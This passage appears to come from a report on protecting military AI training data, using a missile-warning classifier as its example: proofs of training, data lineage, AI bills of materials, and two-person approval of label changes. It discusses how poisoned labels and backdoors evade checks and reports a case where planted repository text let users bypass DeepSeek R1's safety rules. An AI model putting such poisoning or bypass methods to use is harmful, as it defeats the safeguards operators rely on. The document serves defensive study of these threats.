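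A full rerun also takes as much computation as the original training run. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that the trainer save its data batches and regular snapshots of the model, so that a checker can repeat only a few chosen stretches of the run. Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less computation and can be applied to every stretch. A model briefly fits the data it has just seen better than comparable data it has not seen, so a checker can compare each snapshot with the batches reportedly used just before it. They define a proof of training data as any procedure that convinces a checker which data produced a given model, and concede that an efficient one will almost certainly miss a change to a few records.

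Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every step. A program running beside the training software takes a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after each step, hashes the batch of data, and signs the result into a chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data really produces the recorded change. If a fraction of 1% of steps gets checked and the trainer cheated on *k* of them, the chance of detection is

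1 − 0.99ᵏ

If the warning developer trains in batches of 250, one pass through the data takes 4,000 steps. Forty altered labels that appear in each of 30 passes affect about 1,200 steps, and detection is practically certain. If the engineer uses the altered labels in only 40 steps, the chance of detection falls to 33%, although such a brief exposure may not change the classifier much. The weak point is the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it, but an engineer with full control of the computer could try.

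Secure hardware can run that program where the engineer can't tamper with it. Some processors can run software in an isolated area, hash the software as it loads, and sign a statement with a key built into the chip. In the warning example, the statement could attest that a particular training program read a dataset with a particular Merkle root and produced a model with a particular hash. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast but dependent on trust in the chip's maker and the isolated software. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted the signing keys from Intel's version of this hardware.

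A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data that lets a checker confirm a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private inputs or relying on a trusted chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing language model with further training. The trainer first publishes a hash of the starting model and the root of a Merkle tree built from the dataset, whose leaves include each example's source and preprocessing code. For each training step, the trainer then proves that applying the declared calculation to a batch from that dataset turns the old parameters into the new ones. Software combines the step proofs into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes under 200 milliseconds to check.

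To keep proving feasible, Akgül and colleagues train only a small add-on to the model and replace some of the arithmetic with approximations. This made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2% to 3%. One pass through their 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, which would require about 15 to 27 hours of proving if the proofs are generated one at a time.

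Proofs are slow because they must cover every intermediate number in the calculation. Xia and colleagues note that a single fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The step fits on one processor only because the software handles one layer at a time. The table compares the computing requirements.

| Method | Cost | Largest scale reported |
|---|---|---|
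| Transcript tests (Choi and colleagues) | From 1.3% of the original computation | Language models, including one of 1 billion parameters |
| Signed steps with 1% repeated (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory | 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge, add-on only (Akgül and colleagues) | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Model size not reported |
| Zero-knowledge, add-on only (VeriLoRA, in Xia and colleagues) | 2 to 4 minutes per step, about 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion parameters |

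Proving that a whole model was trained correctly from scratch takes far more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards. Even if one such step could handle 250 records, a single pass through the warning dataset would take about 42 days to prove. Liang and colleagues instead certify how a finished model performs on test data that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the model. This takes about two minutes for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that their prototype covers. The certificate doesn't show what data the model was trained on, and a backdoored classifier would pass unless the auditor happened to choose inputs with the trigger.

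A warning classifier is probably small, so the best option seems to be for the Pentagon's testing office to train the model itself from the signed dataset and code. It could then deploy its own model and would not need to check the contractor's parameters. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the checker is not allowed to see the data, as when one ally wants assurance about a classifier trained on another's satellite records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that would also let the ally ask questions about the hidden dataset afterwards, such as how many launches came from a given simulator, and get a provably correct answer. In every case, the proof covers the dataset as recorded, including any false labels.

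### The storage problem

Examining a training run years later requires a record of more than its inputs and output. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full record might include, for every step, the parameters before and after, the optimizer's internal state, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks and say nobody has a scalable solution yet.

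The storage needed for a snapshot of every training step depends on the size of the model. If the warning classifier has 10 million parameters of 4 bytes each, and the optimizer keeps two more 4-byte numbers for each parameter, one snapshot is 120 megabytes. Snapshots of all 120,000 steps would take about 14 terabytes, which is 140 times the size of the dataset, but they would fit on a few disks. A 13-billion-parameter model on the same schedule would need about 19 petabytes.

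Repeatable training would remove the need for most of the storage. If the developer saves a snapshot every 1,000 steps, the warning classifier's run takes up about 14 gigabytes, and anyone can recreate the steps in between from the nearest earlier snapshot, the seeds and the order of the data. If the steps cannot be repeated exactly, they can only be approximated. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on repeatable runs partly because auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

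### Where the record runs out

Many of the 2,000 real launch records may be decades old, with a heat signature and a date but nothing about the sensor's calibration or who chose the label. PROV can represent such a record as an entity with no generating activity. The recorded history then starts with what the developer does know, for instance that an archivist copied the file from a particular tape in 2026, and forward tracing works normally from that point.

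Akgül and colleagues mention that AI models can help to infer missing lineage, but warn of hallucination and confirmation bias. A guessed calibration table looks the same in the graph as a recorded one unless the developer marks it as a reconstruction and names whoever made it. Outside evidence, such as another country's sensor data or a published launch announcement, is better because it can confirm that a missile flew that day, even if nobody knows how the file was processed. Discarding the old records would keep guesses out of the graph but could make the classifier worse. If 600 of the 2,000 launches lack a history, they may include every example of some older missile that is still in service.

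The lineage graph of a simulated launch starts with a simulation run instead of a sensor. The run's inputs are a version of the simulator, a file describing the missile, models of the atmosphere and the sensor, and a random seed. This can be a better record than any real launch has, because the developer can check it by running the simulator again. If the simulator gives identical output each time and the contractor hands over the program, the developer could rerun a random 980 of the 98,000 launches and compare hashes to find out whether the contractor had altered files in bulk. However, the rerun would also reproduce any error in the settings. For example, the missile's burn time may be an intelligence estimate whose own history is doubtful and may be too highly classified to appear in the developer's graph.

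If an AI model generates the launches, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model made each one. They are concerned about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output looks unrelated to the trait. This happens when both models derive from the same base model, so the developer needs to know the ancestry of both the generator and the classifier.

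A pretrained model from someone else is another entity with no recorded history. The NSA and its partners want the same certification for such models as for datasets, and advise caution with any model that lacks it. Flaws in these models can be discovered late. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting it in public code repositories, and that this let users bypass the model's safety rules. Anyone who had built on R1 would have inherited the weakness without handling the text. The warning developer can avoid this by training from scratch, which is realistic for a small classifier but much less so for a system that has to read language.

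The hardest gap to see is work that people do outside the logged system. For example, an engineer might download 200 events, fix their timestamps in a spreadsheet and upload them again. Tools such as MLflow2PROV, which Akgül and colleagues cite, extract lineage from common machine-learning software with little effort from its users, but they don't record the spreadsheet edits. The training software can block honest shortcuts like this one by refusing any file whose hash is not the output of a logged step. But a dishonest engineer could log the altered file as the output of the usual cropping script. To catch this, the developer would have to rerun the script on the parent file and compare the results. Labels can't be checked this way because nobody can rerun an analyst's judgement.

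People take these shortcuts when the approved tools are poor. GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development* quotes Capt. Daniel Rogers, the Coast Guard's deputy chief data and AI officer, as saying that members had uploaded "terabytes" of data into the commercial version of ChatGPT because the Coast Guard could not provide its own tools. The immediate worry is leaks, but any data that came back cleaned or summarised would also have passed through a step that no Coast Guard log recorded.

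### The Air Force's golden record

The Air Force plans to address scattered data with a central store. Darek Kitlinski, chief technology officer of the service's personnel directorate, told a conference in Baltimore that it was creating a "golden record" of training data, according to GovCIO Media. The term usually means the one version of data that everyone agrees to treat as correct. The Air Force would protect this version separately from other training data, let models from different parts of the organisation run on it, and monitor it so that nobody "poisons it or changes things".

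Kitlinski did not describe hashes, signatures or lineage graphs, and the plan comes from a personnel directorate, so it may have little to do with sensor data. Public accounts of other military lineage systems are hard to find, but such systems could as easily be secret as nonexistent.

A single store would help with several of the gaps above. Engineers would have less reason to keep private copies, and a forward search would have only one place to start. But a single store would also concentrate the risk, because an attacker would have one target instead of many, and a false label in the golden record would reach every model that the Air Force trains on it.

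## Bills of materials for data and AI

The lineage graph for the warning classifier stays in its developer's systems. The command that buys the classifier may receive only the finished model, so it needs a shorter document listing what went into the model. Manufacturers call such a list a bill of materials, and software suppliers have adopted the term and the practice.

### How a software bill of materials finds a faulty component

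A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, the components inside those, and so on. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies, sets out what each entry should contain: the component's name, version, producer, licence, hash, at least one standard identifier, and its relationship to other components. Public catalogues of security flaws use the same identifiers, so software can automatically match components to known flaws.

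In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small logging library that thousands of Java programs contained, often through several layers of other libraries. An organisation with SBOMs for its programs could search them for the affected versions in minutes instead of scanning its machines or asking each supplier.

CISA wants an SBOM to be complete enough that a recipient who doesn't find a faulty component listed can conclude that the flaw does not affect them. An author who can't fill in a field should therefore mark it "unknown" or "withheld" instead of leaving it blank.

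CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, and it defines the component hash for executable files only. An SBOM for the warning classifier could therefore meet the guidance in full without listing any of the 1,000,000 training records.

### A data bill of materials for the warning example

A data bill of materials lists the datasets' sources, versions, hashes and licences, and who labelled them. An AI bill of materials also covers the models, code and training settings. A short data bill of materials for dataset version 12 in the warning example could look like this.

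| Field | Background events | Simulated launches | Real launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 900,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| Supplier | Satellite operator | Simulation contractor | Satellite operator |
| Version | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Merkle root (SHA-384) | 3f9a…c2 | b07d…91 | 81be…4d |
| Labelled by | Labelling contractor | The simulator | Government analysts |
| Derived from | Sensor files, calibration table 31 | Simulator 6.2; missile data withheld | Sensor files; calibration unknown for 600 |
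| Licence | Government-owned | One programme per licence | Government-owned |

To turn this into an AI bill of materials, the developer would add the hash of model 12's parameters, the training code with its own SBOM, the training settings (30 passes in batches of 250, and the random seed), and a statement that the model was trained from scratch.

The two gaps in the table call for different responses. The contractor knows the missile data but has chosen not to list it, so the buyer can ask for it through a classified channel. Nobody knows the calibration of the 600 old launches, so the buyer has to decide whether to accept them without it.

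### What the G7 agencies ask for

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a common list of minimum elements for AI systems in May 2026. CISA took part for the United States, and the Italian and German agencies led the work. The list is voluntary and adds to the ordinary SBOM elements. It has seven clusters, which cover the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. The dataset cluster has ten elements:

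1. Name.
2. Description, such as whether the dataset served for training or evaluation.
3. Content, meaning its subject and format.
4. An identifier, such as a web address.
5. A hash.
6. Provenance, which covers sources, creator, collection methods, processing and labelling steps, and how any synthetic data was made.
7. Statistical properties, such as the mean and variance.
8. Sensitivity, including whether the data relates to national security.
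9. Dependencies, meaning the software used to make or maintain the dataset and any dataset it largely derives from.
10. Licence.

Nearly everything in the warning table fits in this list. The labelling contractor would go under provenance, where a supplier could easily omit it by describing the labelling steps without naming who carried them out.

The group asks for a version, a timestamp and the name of the hash algorithm for models, but not for datasets. Versions 11 and 12 of the warning dataset would have different hashes, but a reader could not tell from the ten elements which came later unless the developer put that in the identifier. The suggested hash is "over the dataset file", so if the developer kept labels in a separate table, the hash would not change when a label did. The examples of statistical properties omit the most useful number here, the count of real launches for each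 missile type.

The group concedes that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and must be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those tools help only if someone has already found and published the flaw.

### SPDX, CycloneDX and TAIBOM

The G7 list specifies contents but not a file format. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used SBOM formats. SPDX 3, released in 2024, has separate profiles for AI models and for datasets. The dataset profile has fields for how the data was collected, the sensor used and known biases, and a model's entry can link to a dataset it was "trained on". CycloneDX instead adds types to its general list of components. A model has the type "machine-learning-model", with an attached description of its training, and a training dataset has the type "data", according to the mapping in sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, a proposal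 for software that scores bills of materials.

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX gives a buyer enough reason to trust the entries. They write that SPDX treats datasets as static external files and has no proper way to record a dataset's role or history, and that CycloneDX can't express how datasets relate to each other or tie them to a particular model. Their main criticism is that neither format cryptographically links a dataset, the model trained on it and the descriptions of both.

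TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) signs every item separately. In the warning example, the three datasets would each have a signed entry with a hash, source, access time and licence. A signed "data pack" would group them, another signed entry would tie the pack to the training code, and the model's parameters would point back to that entry. Swapping the simulated launches for another batch would break the link between the data and its signature.

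The criticism of SPDX fits its older versions better than version 3, which has the dataset profile. The comparison is also harsher than the evidence supports. Safronov and colleagues list no dataset validation for SPDX or CycloneDX in their table of use cases, but they acknowledge in the text that both can carry file hashes. A developer could get much of TAIBOM's benefit by putting Merkle roots in a CycloneDX file and signing it. TAIBOM's real addition is to make signatures and links part of the design, so a developer cannot leave them out.

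The same table lists TAIBOM as detecting data poisoning. It detects only changes made after signing, so labels that were already false would pass. Safronov and colleagues say that "trusted" does not mean "secure" in their scheme, which assumes honest data providers and a sound signing system. The scheme does not yet have a procedure for withdrawing trust from a dataset found to be poisoned, which the warning developer would need in a recall.

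The warning dataset is small enough to hash in full. One proposal for very large datasets is to sign hashes of only a sample, but that would be a mistake here because a small sample would probably miss 40 altered records.

### The Army's attempt

The US Army was the first military service to publicly propose an AI bill of materials, or at least the first to draw much attention for it. In 2023 Young Bang, a senior acquisition official, told reporters in Philadelphia that the Army was "toying with the notion" (ExecutiveGov, *Young Bang*). That August, at a conference in Georgia, he called these bills of materials critical and asked companies for their views (Demarest 2023, *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials*). The Army was planning to adopt more algorithms from outside suppliers, Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and Bang wanted to reduce the openings they gave attackers.

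By early 2024, the Army had asked industry how to automate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for Project Linchpin, its pipeline for developing and deploying AI in intelligence and electronic warfare systems. *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an AIBOM with three parts: a software bill of materials (SBOM), a description of the model with its training data and settings, and an account of the data's lineage and pedigree.

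Companies were worried about their trade secrets. The law firm Wiley explained in *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials* that they spend heavily on their algorithms and would not want to give them to a customer who might reverse-engineer them or let a competitor see them. Bang had promised from the start that the Army would not do this, but the concern remained, and on 22 April 2024 he announced that the Army would ask for an "AI summary card" instead. He compared it to a baseball card with a few statistics about the algorithm and its intended use, and said it would threaten companies' intellectual property less (Demarest, 2024, *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards*).

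Public accounts contain much less about the burden on suppliers, although it is a reasonable objection. Trail of Bits, which supported the idea, thought practical tools for tracing data automatically were still years away. Until then, a supplier would have had to compile much of the list by hand and repeat the work at each retraining.

The Army meant to make up for the shorter document with its own checks. Bang said poisoned data and hidden backdoors were easier to keep out in a controlled environment that the Army or the Pentagon owned, Breaking Defense reported. Linchpin would provide that environment, where the Army could test outside algorithms and retrain them on its own data. Linchpin had already awarded two contracts, worth at most $2 million in total, for tools to vet AI. By June 2024 Bang's team had also drafted a "layered defense framework" for the risks of third-party algorithms,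 according to *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024), and the Army was running prize competitions for small companies with defences against attacks on AI.

### The idea returns

Requirements for bills of materials have since reappeared in several places. Contractors who want to work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, will need to prepare bills of materials down to the component level throughout their supply chains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). A programme like this might buy the warning classifier, but it is unclear whether a training dataset would count as a component.

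Congress's explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 defence act says SBOM policies should apply to the Pentagon's AI systems "where feasible", as quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). An amendment dated 25 June 2026 and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) went further, describing a machine-readable "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" detailed enough for the Pentagon to assess quickly how a newly found problem in software, models or data affected a system. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

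Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, presented the fullest military proposal at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. It would package seven items: a description of the model, a description of the training and test data, a record of how the model was trained, a list of pre-trained components, a list of software dependencies, adversarial test results, and the government's rights to each part. The data description would cover how the labels were assigned and what the dataset lacks.

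Courtney wants a standard for a different reason than the Army did in 2023. The Pentagon now wants new models in use within 30 days of public release, and the services do not accept each other's test results. A standard package would travel with a model from one service to another, so the second service would not have to start its assessment from scratch. Courtney gives no cost estimate for the wider framework and acknowledges this limitation.

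According to Courtney, the Pentagon's test manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. A tester who doesn't know what the contractor trained on cannot confirm this independence. If the bill of materials came with a hash of every heat signature in the training data, the tester could find exact matches in the test set and remove them without seeing the contractor's data. This check would not detect slightly altered copies.

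### Who had the better argument?

Bharat Patel, who ran Linchpin, made the Army's best argument. Demarest reported that he wanted to know how a model was originally trained, who had touched it, and whether there "could have been poisons". Only the supplier knows the answers. A test can show that the classifier recognises the launches in the test set, but it will probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the tester does not know. If someone discovers three years later that a dataset was poisoned, earlier test results won't identify the systems that used it.

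A supplier's choice and mixture of data may be most of what it has to sell. A competitor who learned which sources a company used, in what proportions and with which settings, could save years of experiments. Even if the Army kept its promise not to copy anything, a hacker could steal the bill of materials. Companies could also argue that a list they write themselves is weak evidence, so the Army would do better to spend its money on testing.

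The summary card left out too much, because statistics about the algorithm and its intended use don't provide answers to any of Patel's questions. The Army's own environment helps with data that the Army supplies, but a model that arrives already trained retains the effects of its earlier training, and retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor.

As a compromise, a supplier could give the Army the hash of each dataset and mark the rest "withheld". If investigators later identified a poisoned dataset, the Army could check the list for its hash. The hashes would reveal nothing about private data, but anyone with the list could identify a public dataset by hashing it and looking for a match. For the warning classifier, the trade-secret objection applies mainly to the simulation contractor, because the government owns the data from real events.

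### What a buyer can check

A bill of materials is the supplier's declaration. According to CISA, the author's signature shows where an SBOM came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It does not show whether the SBOM is accurate and complete, and the minimum elements do not cover that either.

Anyone who holds the data can check some entries in the warning table. The buyer can count the 2,000 real launches and recompute their Merkle root. A buyer who also has the simulator can rerun some of the simulated launches. The entry "Labelled by government analysts" remains an unverified claim unless the analysts signed their labels.

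If the buyer receives only the model, it can't check the hashes either, because it has no data to hash. The hashes still commit the supplier to one version of the data, so if an accident leads to an investigation, the supplier can't produce a cleaner dataset and pass it off as the one on the list. But only the methods for verifying training, which need records from the training run, would catch a supplier who listed one dataset and trained on another.

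Omissions are the hardest errors to find in a bill of materials. For example, an engineer at the developer might have too few examples of gas flares and add 30,000 from a public website without telling anyone. For ordinary software, CISA suggests tools that examine the finished program for components missing from the list. No comparable tool can identify every dataset used to train a model from its parameters. A buyer who receives the data can at least retrain the classifier on the listed datasets and check whether it performs the same.

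A static list also omits anything that happened during training. Trail of Bits gave the example of an attacker who can corrupt a model by controlling the order of its training data, even if every record is genuine. It recommended extending the Army's list to cover the labels, the labelling procedure and the security of the data pipeline, and pairing the list with separate checks on the data and the training environment.

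### No catalogue of bad datasets

The Log4j search worked because a public catalogue named the flaw and the affected versions. In 2024, Trail of Bits found no robust equivalent for models and data pipelines, and said the proposed databases did not clearly define an AI vulnerability. A library flaw is also the same for everyone who uses the library, whereas 40 mislabelled launches might ruin one classifier and make no difference to another that has better simulations.

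Without a catalogue, the warning developer's bill of materials could not expose false labels, but it would still show the buyer where information is missing. The buyer could also check the sources against its own rules and find, for example, that the contractor generated launches with a model from a Chinese developer whose AI the Pentagon may not use. The bill would also show which systems share a supplier. If five warning and tracking systems all depend on one simulator, the Pentagon might want to examine that simulator before anyone reports a problem.

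A catalogue of bad datasets would need careful matching rules. The hash of a whole dataset changes if the developer drops a single record, so a poisoned public dataset would no longer match once the developer had filtered it. Hashes of individual records would still match after filtering. The developer would need to publish a hash of each heat signature alone, because the leaf hashes in its Merkle tree also cover the developer's own numbering and labels. The full list would be small enough to attach to the bill of materials. Resizing or converting a record would still break the match.

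Nobody outside the programme can examine a classified military archive, so no public catalogue will list it. A warning about the data would have to come from another office that had used it, through a channel both offices could access.

### Would the list help an attacker?

Researchers testing the split-view attack on web datasets used the published list of addresses to find expired domains to buy. A bill of materials for the warning classifier could be just as helpful to an attacker, who could see the names of the simulation and labelling contractors and target the one with the weaker security. If it also gave the number of real launches for each missile type, an enemy could see which type the classifier was least prepared to recognise and exploit that without poisoning any data.

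This is a good argument against publishing the list, but a weak one against having it. CISA accepts access controls as long as they do not stop authorised parties from sharing an SBOM or using it in their security tools. The buyer could store the warning classifier's list at the same classification level as the data. A central database of these lists for every Pentagon system would help in a recall but would also be an attractive target, so it might be safer to store only the hashes centrally and leave supplier names with each programme.

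### Certification by suppliers

The NSA and its partners recommend that suppliers certify that their data is free of known compromises. The agencies ask more of curators, the people who assemble datasets. When curators publish a dataset, they should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material.

Without a catalogue, very little data is known to be compromised, so a simulation contractor who had never checked anything could honestly sign the supplier's certificate. The promise recommended for curators is too strict, because nobody can be sure that a million records contain no inaccurate material. The qualifier "to the best of their ability" makes it easier to keep, but commits less able curators to very little.

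The agencies' suggestion about filtering is more useful. They write that curators and model providers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. The simulation contractor could certify that it had compared a random sample of 1,000 of its simulated launches with recorded ones, and attach the results. The buyer could then repeat the comparison, so a false certification would be easier to prove than a false statement of belief about poisoning.

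A certificate also needs to be dated and to oblige the contractor to report later discoveries. If the contractor learns in 2028 that an employee altered the missile files in 2026, its 2026 certificate is misleading, even though it was honest when signed. A contract could require the contractor to notify every buyer within a set number of days and list the hashes of the affected batches. The warning developer could then check those hashes against its own bill of materials the same day.

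## Two-person integrity for label changes

Two-person integrity requires that a second authorised person, who can tell whether a label change is right, approve it before it takes effect. Other controls do not provide this check, because a supplier's certificate does not stop an analyst from entering a false label and a signature only records who entered it.

### From bank vaults to nuclear weapons

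*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces the two-person rule to an industry that wanted to protect financial assets and limit its liability. The familiar image of the rule is two officers turning keys to launch a missile.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people for any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. The 1996 edition had almost the same wording.

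The Committee on National Security Systems' 2015 glossary defines two-person control as the continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and familiar with the security requirements. It reserves this term for cryptographic material used in nuclear command and control. It defines two-person integrity as a system of storage and handling that keeps anyone from having access alone to certain cryptographic keys, and again requires each person to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. An older U.S. Air Force instruction applies two-person integrity to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. Neither term officially covers training labels, so applying the rule to them is an extension by analogy.

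*Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, an older Department of Energy order, requires each person to have technical knowledge and to be "in a position to detect" a wrong operation. The detection requirement is the one most worth applying to label changes. A clerk who can't read a heat signature lacks the knowledge to review a label. A skilled analyst has that knowledge but can't detect a wrong change if all they see is a ticket asking for record 700,001 to become "not a launch".

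The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) goes further and counts a violation whenever a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing. For the warning dataset, the equivalent is any account that can write to the label table by itself. The document also bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team, and whoever controls entry to a restricted zone from pairing with someone inside it. By the same logic, two new analysts should not approve each other's changes, and the administrator who grants access to the labelling tool should not be anyone's second approver.

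### Dual authorisation for computer systems

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the standard US catalogue, calls the same idea dual authorisation. The catalogue offers this control for protecting audit records, deleting backups and changing system components, among other actions.

The Pentagon's tailoring guide lists the version of dual authorization for system changes. According to myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces the text, two qualified people must approve and implement each change and are accountable for it. They need the skill to tell whether changes are "correct implementations of approved changes". This wording suits software, where a committee has already approved an update and the two people confirm that engineers installed it. A label has no earlier approval to compare it with. A developer could follow the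 text literally by having two database administrators confirm that the record now reads "not a launch", as the ticket asked, without either looking at the event.

The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* gives a related NIST requirement for critical or sensitive operations that affect the government's sensitive unclassified information. A buyer could write the requirement into the warning developer's contract and specify that it covers label changes.

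### Who proposes it for training data

Banerjee and Aarne call for "multi-party authorization for dataset modifications", alongside access limits and write-once storage, but do not specify how many parties should approve a change or what they should check. They write for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models and explicitly do not extend the same requirements to lesser systems, so their proposal does not cover a missile-warning classifier. The rule is arguably easier to apply there, because two people can approve each of 2,000 real launches but not each of trillions of words.

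The NSA and its partners ask only for a signature from the person who makes a revision, but their advice on web-crawled data comes closer to a second approval. A developer could accept a captioned image only if the same image and caption appear together on many different websites. The websites then act like additional reviewers, because an attacker would have to poison many of them.

### A procedure for one change

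Suppose an analyst wants to change record 700,001 from "launch" to "not a launch". The labelling tool could handle it like this:

1. The analyst submits the record's identifier, the old and proposed labels, a reason, and the evidence, such as a track from another sensor. The dataset does not change yet.
2. The tool picks a reviewer at random from the qualified analysts, leaving out the proposer, the proposer's supervisor and anyone who labelled the record before.
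3. The reviewer sees the heat signature and the evidence, but not the labels or the proposer's reason, and chooses a label.
4. If the reviewer's label matches the proposal, both people sign the same entry, which contains the identifier, both labels and the hash of the heat signature. If it does not match, a third analyst decides, and the old label stays in force until then.
5. The tool writes the entry and its signatures to the append-only log. It logs rejected proposals too.

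The training software rejects any label change that lacks valid signatures from two different people. Pedersen distinguishes engineered safeguards, such as a vault with two locks, from human ones, which depend on people following a procedure. The signature check is closer to an engineered safeguard than an instruction to "get a colleague to check" would be. This matters because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, senior leaders often have authority to override security controls.

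In step 3, a reviewer who looks up the current label can work out the proposed one, since there are only two labels. To prevent this, the developer can mix in decoys, which are records that nobody has proposed to change. It can also plant deliberately false changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known-malicious samples to test whether data filters still work, and the same method works for testing reviewers. If the developer plants 100 false changes in a year and reviewers reject 60, it has a measured catch rate of 60% to plan with.

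The rule must also cover other ways of changing what the model learns about an event, such as deleting a launch from the training data or collecting feedback from users. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA let its analysts mark a system's outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the algorithm learned from. Deborah Frincke, then the agency's research director, described this as a strength, and for many tasks it probably is. But in a warning system, one operator's thumbs-down on a real launch could become a training label that nobody else had seen.

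Urgency is a common objection to two-person rules, but it hardly applies to label changes, because a corrected label has no effect until the next training run. The general text on dual authorisation in *NIST SP 800-53*, reproduced by G5 Cybersecurity, tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when they need an immediate response. That risk is serious for an operator who has to shut down a failing system.

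### Labelling twice and measuring agreement

A two-person rule for label changes does not catch errors in the original labels. If an analyst labels a launch "not a launch" on the first pass and nobody proposes a change, no reviewer sees the error. Double labelling addresses this by having two people label every record independently. A third person can then adjudicate their disagreements, but this does not help when the first two agree on the wrong label.

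Double labelling also measures how consistent the analysts are. The share of records on which they agree is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two analysts label the same 1,000 events. Each labels 20 events as launches, but they agree on only 10 of them. They still agree on 98% of all events, because both label 970 as background.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

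κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.98. The chance agreement pₑ is what two people would reach if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Both would say "launch" with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and "not a launch" with probability 0.98 × 0.98, which add up to 0.9608. Kappa is therefore 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.49 is poor for a task this important, despite the 98% observed agreement.

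Kappa is much better at detecting vague instructions and poorly trained analysts than at detecting sabotage. If two analysts agree on everything except that one deliberately hides one launch in twenty, kappa is still 0.97, which most projects would consider very good. Kappa also doesn't show which analyst is right.

### What it costs

Reviewing 1,000 changes a month at three minutes each takes 50 hours, or about a third of one analyst's time. Adding an equal number of decoys doubles that. Relabelling all 1,000,000 records at 30 seconds each takes about 8,300 hours, or four to five years of work for one person.

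A second review of only the 2,000 events labelled as launches takes 100 hours at three minutes each, but it catches only background events mislabelled as launches. Finding launches mislabelled as background requires a second review of all 900,000 background events, which takes 7,500 hours. A faster option is to compare the times and places of background events with launch announcements and tracks from other sensors, and have two people examine any that match. This would still miss secret launches that no other sensor detected.

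Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the security measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes" and that the friction keeps companies from adopting them. If only label changes need a second person, the extra work seems modest for a missile-warning system. A shortage of qualified reviewers is more likely to be a problem than a shortage of time. If only three analysts know a particular foreign missile well enough to recognise its heat signature, each of them will review the other two's work for years.

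### What it buys

If a reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each bad change, the chance that ten bad changes all pass is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The table shows how this chance varies with the catch rate, including for an attacker who wants to relabel all 40 launches of one missile type.

| Share of bad changes that reviewers catch | Chance that all 10 pass | Chance that all 40 pass | Average number of the 40 that pass |
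|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | About 1 in a trillion | 20 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.01% | 32 |
| 10% | 35% | 1.5% | 36 |
| 2% | 82% | 45% | 39 |

Even a mediocre reviewer will probably catch at least one bad change if the attacker needs many. But as the last column shows, reviewers who catch half of the bad changes also let half through, so an attacker who wants 20 false labels can get them by proposing 40 if the developer treats every rejection as an honest mistake. Most of the protection comes from how the developer responds to rejections. An unexplained false proposal about a real launch should lead someone to re-examine all of that analyst's recent changes, including those that passed.

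### How independence fails

The arithmetic assumes that each review is a fresh, honest judgement. In practice, several things link the reviews together.

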